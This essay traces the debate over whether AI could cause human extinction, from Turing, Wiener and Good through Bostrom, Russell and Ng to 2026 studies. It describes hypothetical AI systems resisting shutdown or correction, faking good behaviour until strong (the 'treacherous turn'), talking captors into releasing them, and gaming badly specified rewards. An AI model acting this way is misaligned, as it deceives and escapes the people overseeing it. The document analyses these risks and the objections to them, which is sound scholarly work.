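# Are warnings of human extinction from AI extreme? The objections and the replies, 1951 to 2026

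## What the extinction warnings claim and how critics object

Since the early 1950s, some scientists and philosophers have warned that people may build machines more capable than themselves, lose control of them and die out as a result. Others think the warning is false or exaggerated, and some think it does harm. The dispute stayed small for decades, then grew after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. It grew again in 2023, when hundreds of AI experts and public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

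Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They write that superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above frogs or field mice.

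Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned. Control is separate from alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers with good enough safeguards might keep even a misaligned system in check.

Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies, not the chance of a catastrophe that many people survive. Existential risk is broader and also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, including permanent loss of control. If people survived but could never remove machines from power, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. Both sides blur these terms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that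 the AI company founder Aidan Gomez, a critic, used "existential threats" and "long-term risks" interchangeably, and that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who issues warnings, used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably.

Two fields have developed around such worries. AI safety is research and policy to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems. AI ethics is research and policy on harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. Some people work in both, though the fields have often competed for attention and money. Advocates of early concern ("advocates" below) argue that work on alignment should begin before superintelligence exists. Critics hold that the extinction warnings are false, overstated, premature or harmful, whatever they think of AI's other risks.

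### The argument in five premises

AI could contribute to human extinction if people misused it, for example if terrorists used it to design a pathogen. The more prominent worry, as Swoboda and colleagues note, is that an AI system will pursue goals of its own that conflict with human survival.

1. Superintelligence is possible. The brain is a physical system, and no known law of physics prevents a machine from surpassing it. Some critics agree: the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, presumes that superintelligence will come eventually.

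2. It may come within a time that matters. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect AGI within a decade. AI that helps to build better AI could shorten the wait for superintelligence, in a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion.

3. Its goals may differ from ours. Developers do not write out a modern system's goals line by line. They train it by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour.

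4. A system with such goals would resist correction. Shutdown would thwart almost any aim, and so would a rewrite of the aim itself. A capable system would therefore have a reason to prevent both, whatever it was trying to achieve, which is one case of what philosophers call instrumental convergence.

5. It could prevail. A superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet, break into critical infrastructure or talk people into leaving it switched on. Rendall and colleagues liken human hopes of controlling such a system to gorillas trying to control humans.

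The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a well-known example of a badly specified goal. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because trials on the whole population are the fastest way to find a cure. The system has followed the request literally, but the person left out nearly everything they cared about.

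There are real cases on a far smaller scale. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its trainers rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the red brick on end and let go. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sound instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for policymakers, describes an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Thorstad, a philosopher and a critic, accepts that such failures happen but doubts they would ever grow large enough to threaten humanity.

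The argument does not require the AI system to be malicious. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant but bears the ants no ill will. The system does not have to be conscious either, since training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the system has experiences.

Other writers break the argument into different premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six. One is that companies and governments would have strong incentives to build powerful systems that act on their own. The last is that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, so Carlsmith's conclusion covers futures in which people survive without power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, use only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful,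 and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If either is false, humanity survives. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* also uses two premises, but different ones: superintelligence is possible and would escape human control, and almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

However the argument is divided into steps, a critic has to refute only one of them. Some deny that anyone can build systems powerful enough, and others, including Thorstad, deny that a wide range of systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. A few philosophers reject even the step that seems safest, that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. They argue that our descendants might suffer or that wiser successors might take our place.

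### Possible, likely, near, and a reason to act

The argument's premises use "may" and "could", so it establishes at most that AI could cause human extinction. Many warnings go further, so it helps to separate four claims: that extinction from AI is possible, that it is likely, that it is near, and that the risk should change policy now.

Each of these claims needs its own support. A coherent account of how AI could cause human extinction is enough to show that it is possible. Showing that it is likely requires weighing that route against all the others, and showing that it is near requires a forecast of when machines will reach the necessary abilities. The case for new policy depends on costs as well as odds. Governments sometimes spend money on dangers they consider improbable, for example by building defences against a once-in-a-thousand-years flood.

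A critic who calls the warnings "extreme" may have any of the four in mind. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) objects to the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarks that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. But he distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom", and mocks the doom. Marcus objects to the timeline given by Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and told a television interviewer in September 2026 that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus answered that nobody need worry about that scenario, but insisted that AI already does harm and poses many real risks.

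Marcus had made a similar distinction in 2023, finding the extinction threat overblown but still wanting strong regulation. That March, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), Marcus joined more than 1,000 people in signing an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, but did not sign the Statement on AI Risk two months later. Between the letter and the statement, TerraDaily reported, Marcus told a US Senate hearing that AI needed a national or international agency to govern it.

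Many specialists think the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated but still think researchers should be concerned about them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about those risks. If everyone answered all the questions, at least a fifth must have held both of the last two views. The sample is small, only a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and the answers predate the advances of 2026, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, though the overlap is harder to dismiss.

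Researchers also distinguish claims about possibility from claims about likelihood. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of behaviours that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The evidence came from systems available up to mid-2025, mostly in artificial test settings. They add that weak plausibility is "not grounds for inaction". The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. An earlier survey, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

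The case for acting now does not depend on a date, either. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* told policymakers that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control and that the likelihood and timing of any future risk were uncertain, but that decisions made today would still affect whether later systems posed one. A reader can accept all of that and still think Alexander's odds are absurd. Proving that extinction is possible therefore does not answer a critic who disputes the date, and a critic who refutes a forecast for 2030 has not refuted the other three claims.

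### The main objections

The two sides seldom differ over whether extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists about existential risk. On average, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts and 11% concerned values. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled permanently, both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. One podcast is a narrow sample of the debate, although this one has hosted many of the debate's leading figures.

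Critics press seven objections more than any others:

- Superintelligence is too far off to worry about now. AI researchers have made this case for decades, and Koçak and colleagues counted ten podcast guests who saw no credible near-term path to it.
- A machine would have no motive to harm us, because people design AI systems and evolution does not, so the systems lack the drives that make animals fight for survival and dominance. This too comes mainly from AI researchers, LeCun above all.
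- The probabilities are made up, and a figure such as "20%" lends a guess an air of measurement. Academics tend to raise this one, and Pinker's ridicule of Alexander's odds is in the same spirit.
- Talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI does today, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Ethicists such as Timnit Gebru lead here, but the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell has said much the same, and so has Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, while an executive at Meta.
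- The warnings serve the AI companies, since they make the products sound powerful and help executives to shape the rules. Gebru and other ethicists argue this, as does the science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay of 2026 that presents extinction as a story imposed by the industry.
- Nobody has given a convincing account of how a superintelligent system would kill every last person. Marcus makes this complaint against Coxon and against advocates generally.
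- Predictions of doom have a record of false alarms. Pinker has set the fear of AI beside older fears of overpopulation and resource shortages, and Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that people who work in AI have mostly predicted wrongly. Politicians who oppose new AI rules also use the argument.

The objections address different claims. Critics who call the warnings a distraction are disputing the demand for policy, and may have no opinion about whether extinction is possible. Those who object to the probabilities leave open that the true chance is high. Those who say a machine would have no motive deny the premises about goals and resistance, and if they are right, the later steps of the argument hardly matter.

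Field's survey gives a rough idea of who finds which objection persuasive. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks, industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Academics agreed more than the other groups that AGI is too far away to worry about, averaging 3.18, and industry respondents agreed more than the others that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, averaging 3.50. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

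Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about basic AI safety concepts. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Field takes the link between knowledge and worry as a sign that explaining the concepts would change minds, but people who already find the danger credible may also be more likely to read about it.

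## 1951 to 2009: the first warnings and rebuttals

In 1951 *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, by the mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, disputed the then common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". Turing described how a machine might learn from experience and improve, and thought that once this began "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. The passage appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early warnings by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute devoted to the danger. The timeline starts in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler, who feared that machines would come to rule the world and wanted people to destroy them all before that happened.

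Turing returned to the subject that year in a radio talk, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). He said people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but even then our species would feel "greatly humbled". If the danger came at all, he expected it within the next thousand years. Neither the talk nor his earlier text predicts extinction or proposes doing anything about the machines.

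### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The first full exchange came nine years later in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked a commonplace much like the one Turing had attacked, that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wrote that this was false and that people had used it to mock Butler.

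His evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each move by adding up factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, each with a fixed weight, and makes the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games and adjusts the weights to best fit its wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could clearly beat the person who had written it. The programmer had chosen which factors to count but not their final weights, and could not foresee the program's tactics.

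Wiener granted that people might in principle understand anything their machines did, but he worried that they would not understand it in time. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if he knows how to brake. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may likewise go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

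Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win on points.

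None of these machines is superintelligent. Wiener expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of thinking "for a long time at least". His argument requires only that a machine is fast, its purpose is badly stated and nobody can step in.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* in September. In the extract given by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical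 as machines.

This is a fair answer to Butler, because a machine without a will cannot resent its owners or decide to rule them. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly. Samuel's own wording allows for this, because what a programmer specifies in advance may not be what the programmer wants.

The subsidiary intentions are a bigger problem for Samuel, because instrumental convergence works through such derived aims. Nobody would have told the bottle factory to stay switched on, but that aim follows from the one it was given. So on Samuel's own premises, a machine could resist its operators without having a will.

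Two years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, answered a similar objection in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). The objection was that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. Good replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain. He also thought the cliché that a computer does only what its programmers tell it had "begun to wear thin", now that programs could play draughts and prove theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of.

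Samuel never changed his mind. He took the technology seriously, and in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, in comments for a mathematician who had sent him an early paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) described Wiener in his later years as almost paranoid about automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified". In what looks like an earlier draft, Samuel accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

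The same comments show that the two men largely agreed about what a machine is. Samuel quoted with approval Wiener's 1952 remark that machines were dangerous because they were "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had an independent will. Samuel thought this was still true in 1981 and found it reassuring. But a badly chosen purpose is one of those shortcomings, and a fast machine that carries it out very effectively still causes harm, even if the programmer is at fault.

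Samuel could have argued more convincingly that people usually notice such mistakes and correct them before they do much damage. That was true of most machines in 1960, and apart from nuclear war, Wiener gave little reason to expect mistakes that would endanger the whole human species. But Wiener's point about purposes has lasted, and Russell later based a general criticism of AI design on the difficulty of stating objectives completely and correctly.

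### Good's intelligence explosion

Good gave a reason to expect machines that people could not correct. In 1959 he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" that might lead to Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

His 1962 essay describes how to get there. The hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

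The best-known version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
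5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often drop the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He was writing as an enthusiast in the middle of the Cold War.

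Good also answered a colleague, the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

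The argument is weakest at its fourth step. A machine that can improve its own design might do so only slightly or slowly. Suppose each round of redesign brings half the gain of the round before. The gains are then 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and they never add up to more than 2, however many rounds there are. An explosion requires each gain to lead to another at least as large. The philosopher David Chalmers later made this assumption explicit in *The Singularity*, as the claim that extra intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create intelligence. Good gave no evidence for it. An editor of the 1962 volume had already inserted a note in Good's essay, objecting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

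Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965, according to SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, an online list of failed forecasts, he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. These errors count against him as a forecaster but do little to weaken the five steps, none of which includes a date.

By 1970 Good was arguing that the subject needed attention even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, because the consequences would be so large. He asked for an association to study the safeguards. He no longer trusted that people could switch the machine off, because it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. So he wrote that people should keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

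Good had lost his optimism by 1998, when he wrote in a third-person autobiographical note that he now suspected the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his famous paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines, and he said people were lemmings. His opinion of the people building the machines had changed, but he gave no new argument about the machines themselves.

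### Joy's alarm and the case for adaptation

For most of this period, the warnings reached few people outside science fiction. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threatened our existence but still urged developing them quickly, because a more capable civilisation could better survive plagues and asteroids. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine confined. He reasoned that a machine thinking a million times faster than its captors would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

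Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the subject to a much wider public with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a long essay in *Wired* in April 2000. The essay covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together. Joy argued that these technologies differed from earlier dangers because their products, such as an engineered germ or a self-replicating robot, might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also needed rare materials and large installations, but the new technologies might need little more than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

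Joy based his warning about robots on trends in hardware. He expected that by about 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough for human-level intelligence. He adopted Moravec's view that species rarely survive an encounter with a superior competitor. He proposed relinquishment, meaning that scientists should give up research that was too dangerous, even if that meant giving up some knowledge. This went much further than Good, who had wanted safeguards for a machine he hoped to see.

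John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied within weeks in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They objected that Joy had projected the technology forward without accounting for changes in society, though they did not claim that the technologies were harmless. They argued that governments, courts, markets, professional bodies and protest movements all redirect a technology as it spreads. Their best example was genetically modified food, which had recently looked unstoppable until public opposition, above all in Europe, forced the companies to retreat.

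They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 … a million", treating every step after the first few as trivial. A great many steps separated a molecule that copies itself in a laboratory from a robot species, and nobody knew how to take most of them.

Both criticisms apply to Joy's essay. A forecast of doom usually assumes that nobody will do much to prevent it, and people often do a good deal. But the modified food reached the shops gradually, in products that people could see and refuse, and the protesters had time to organise. Society adapts by noticing a problem and responding to it. Wiener argued that a machine may act faster than its owners can notice, and Good argued that machines may improve faster than anyone can respond. Brown and Duguid's reply is therefore strong if AI advances slowly and its failures are visible and reversible, but it does not show that AI will advance that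 way. Adaptation also depends on somebody raising the alarm, so the retreat over modified food is hardly evidence against raising alarms in general.

### Yudkowsky on bias

In 2000, the year of Joy's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It resembled the association that Good had asked for, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within a few years Yudkowsky came to think that such a system would be dangerous unless its makers took great care over its goals, and the institute changed course. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

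In 2008, Yudkowsky set out the case for academic readers in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Much of the chapter concerns the mistakes people make when they think about AI. We predict what other people will do by imagining ourselves in their place, which works because human brains are so alike. The same method misleads us about machines. Some people expect a machine to crave power, as in the films, and others expect it to grow kinder as it grows wiser. Yudkowsky rejected both views, and to that extent he agreed with Samuel. He thought the machine would neither love nor hate us but would have other uses for the atoms we are made of.

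A second mistake is to picture intelligence on a scale from the village idiot to Einstein, although the two are almost level compared with a mouse or a chimpanzee. A machine could look hopeless for decades while it stayed below the village idiot, then pass both in a short time. The warning seems absurd until very late to anyone using the human scale.

Yudkowsky also illustrated the weak link in Good's argument with numbers borrowed from the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one further fission. Similarly, if each improvement an AI system makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements in all. At 1.0006, it keeps growing. A tiny change in the system could therefore end a long quiet period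 and start an explosion of improvements. The analogy shows that slow progress in the past is weak evidence of slow progress later. But it gives no reason to think that AI research will ever cross the threshold, and Yudkowsky had no measurement of how close it was.

In a companion chapter on cognitive biases, he explained why people discount disasters they have never seen. They judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember a human extinction. After small floods, people prepare for small floods but neglect the possibility of a large one.

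The same chapter also gives critics an argument. People tend to find a detailed story more probable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. In a 1982 experiment, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations, and gave a higher figure. This error could make a detailed account of machines taking over the world seem more probable than it is. Because bias can lead people either to dismiss a real danger or to believe in an imaginary one, finding bias does not settle whether the danger is real. Yudkowsky knew this, and advised readers to argue about the facts before diagnosing their opponents' biases.

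### The AAAI panel

Most AI researchers had ignored all this. The profession's first organised response came in 2008 and 2009, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. He convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its roughly two dozen members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Oren Etzioni, Sebastian Thrun and the philosopher Margaret Boden, but nobody from the Singularity Institute. In February 2009 the panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering.

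One group discussed the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, another the disruption AI might cause in the nearer term, and a third ethical and legal questions. That August, the interim report recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. It gave very little argument for this scepticism. It noted that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwell on radical outcomes and overlook the ordinary opportunities and problems of AI. Horvitz told the *New York Times* that technologists were offering almost religious visions, which reminded him of the Rapture.

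The panel's scepticism deserves some weight because its members knew better than almost anyone how limited the systems of 2009 were. But that knowledge is mainly relevant to whether the danger was near. The report does not discuss the steps in Good's argument or Wiener's warning about a badly stated purpose, and a panel with no committed advocate was unlikely to pursue either.

Even so, the panel's members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some of them also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a study of the forms it could take, which might show how likely each was. The report recommended explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable about the radical scenarios, though it gave little of that explanation itself.

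## 2014 to 2016: is superintelligence too far away to worry about?

Few people outside computer science noticed the AAAI panel's report in 2009. By 2014 newspapers were writing about the danger from AI, and AI researchers who thought it was exaggerated had to answer in public. They usually answered that superintelligence was too far away to worry about.

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published the first warning to reach a mass audience, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, in the British newspaper the *Independent* on 1 May 2014. They wrote it with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek on the occasion of a Johnny Depp film. The four wrote that it would be "potentially our worst mistake in history" to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. If aliens sent a message saying that they would arrive in a few decades, they argued,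 people would not tell them to call when they got here and then do nothing, yet this was more or less how the four thought people were treating AI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them build nests and watch for the cat. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough, and that taming can wait until they have one.

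Bostrom's case for learning to control superintelligence before building it began with Good's intelligence explosion. He added that the first system to go through one might gain so large a lead that nobody could oppose it. The book also argues that such a system could have the wrong goals and resist correction. Its most important point about timing is that engineers may not be able to find out whether the system is safe by trying it, as they normally do with machines. A system that knows its makers will switch it off if it misbehaves has a reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it plans to do once it is strong. Bostrom called the later change in behaviour a treacherous turn. If he was right, good behaviour in the laboratory is poor evidence of good behaviour later, and people have to solve alignment before the first superintelligent system exists.

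Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Hawking and Bill Gates also voiced worries over the following months. A contributor to Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) objected that none of the three had done substantial work on AI. This was a fair reason not to accept Musk's warning on his authority, but it does not apply to Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, or to Turing, Wiener and Good.

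### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst ideas and policies against technology. In December, ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees, including "alarmists" such as Musk and Hawking, campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", and states that limited automatic licence plate readers. In January, ITIF (2016) announced that the "alarmists" had won a month-long public vote with 27%.

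Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, thought that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" would frighten policymakers and the public into supporting less AI research and adoption, and that everyone would lose the growth in jobs and wages that AI could bring. He did not think Musk or Hawking were personally Luddites, and remarked that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk.

Gizmodo answered that the people ITIF had in mind, many of whom had signed an open letter in January 2015, wanted responsible oversight so that society would benefit from AI. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* objected to the prize itself, arguing that not all innovation is good. A few years later Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, likened the charge to calling nuclear engineers Luddites for pointing out that a fission reaction needs to be controlled.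 He added that accidents deprive people of a technology's benefits more than warnings do. Between 1991 and 2010 the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster.

The nuclear example also supports Atkinson. Germany decided to close working reactors after an accident in Japan, and many people now think fear deprived the country of clean electricity. But Atkinson's prediction about AI was wrong. Investment in AI has grown enormously since 2016, even as the warnings have grown louder. Even if the warnings had reduced investment, that would not have shown they were false.

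### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng gave the best-known version of the objection that superintelligence is too far away to worry about. Ng had sat on the AAAI panel, taught at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, and in 2015 he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, a colonised Mars might be crowded and polluted and people might be dying there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively.

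Ng had a technical reason for expecting a long wait. By then, translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people. He concluded that people must learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a later and shorter version of his argument, Ng wrote of Mars that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet!" He added that the fear was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom" when they should be preparing for the loss of jobs.

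The translation example is now out of date. Ng was right that machines learn differently from us, and today's systems still learn from far more text than any person could read, but this did not stop them from catching up at translation. They now translate between English and Chinese very well.

His comparison contains the claims that the danger is centuries away and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. Contributors to the online forum LessWrong noticed at the time, in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), that the second claim is quite different from saying there is no danger. One of them reported a milder view from Yann LeCun, who thought that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was, and that people should talk about the risk but not yet act on it.

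Russell answered the first claim by saying that the right time to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

Suppose the danger will arrive in 30 years and a solution takes 25 years to develop. People then have to start within five years. If they wait ten, they finish in year 35, five years too late, even though the danger was still 20 years away when they began. But if the danger is 300 years away, they can wait 275 years, and Ng is right to spend his time on something else.

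In practice nobody knows the date, and uncertainty strengthens the case for starting early. Suppose the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, so that the average is still 30, and the solution still takes 25. If work starts today, the chance that the danger arrives before the solution is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. If work starts in ten years, the chance is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The delay raises the chance by 25 percentage points, even though the danger is on average 30 years away.

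Advocates had said much the same before Ng spoke. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists typically expected. It called for research to begin anyway, arguing that a good outcome would take several decades of research and coordination.

Russell also called the Mars comparison false. It sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to send billions of people to Mars. Companies and governments, however, were already putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

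Ng's second claim is harder to answer, because starting early doesn't help if the early work is useless. Much of the mathematical theory that MIRI developed in those years has had little bearing on today's language models. But some useful work was possible only two years after Ng said he did not know how to do any. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worried about superintelligence, trained simulated robots by asking people which of two attempts looked better. Developers later used the same method to make chatbots follow instructions.

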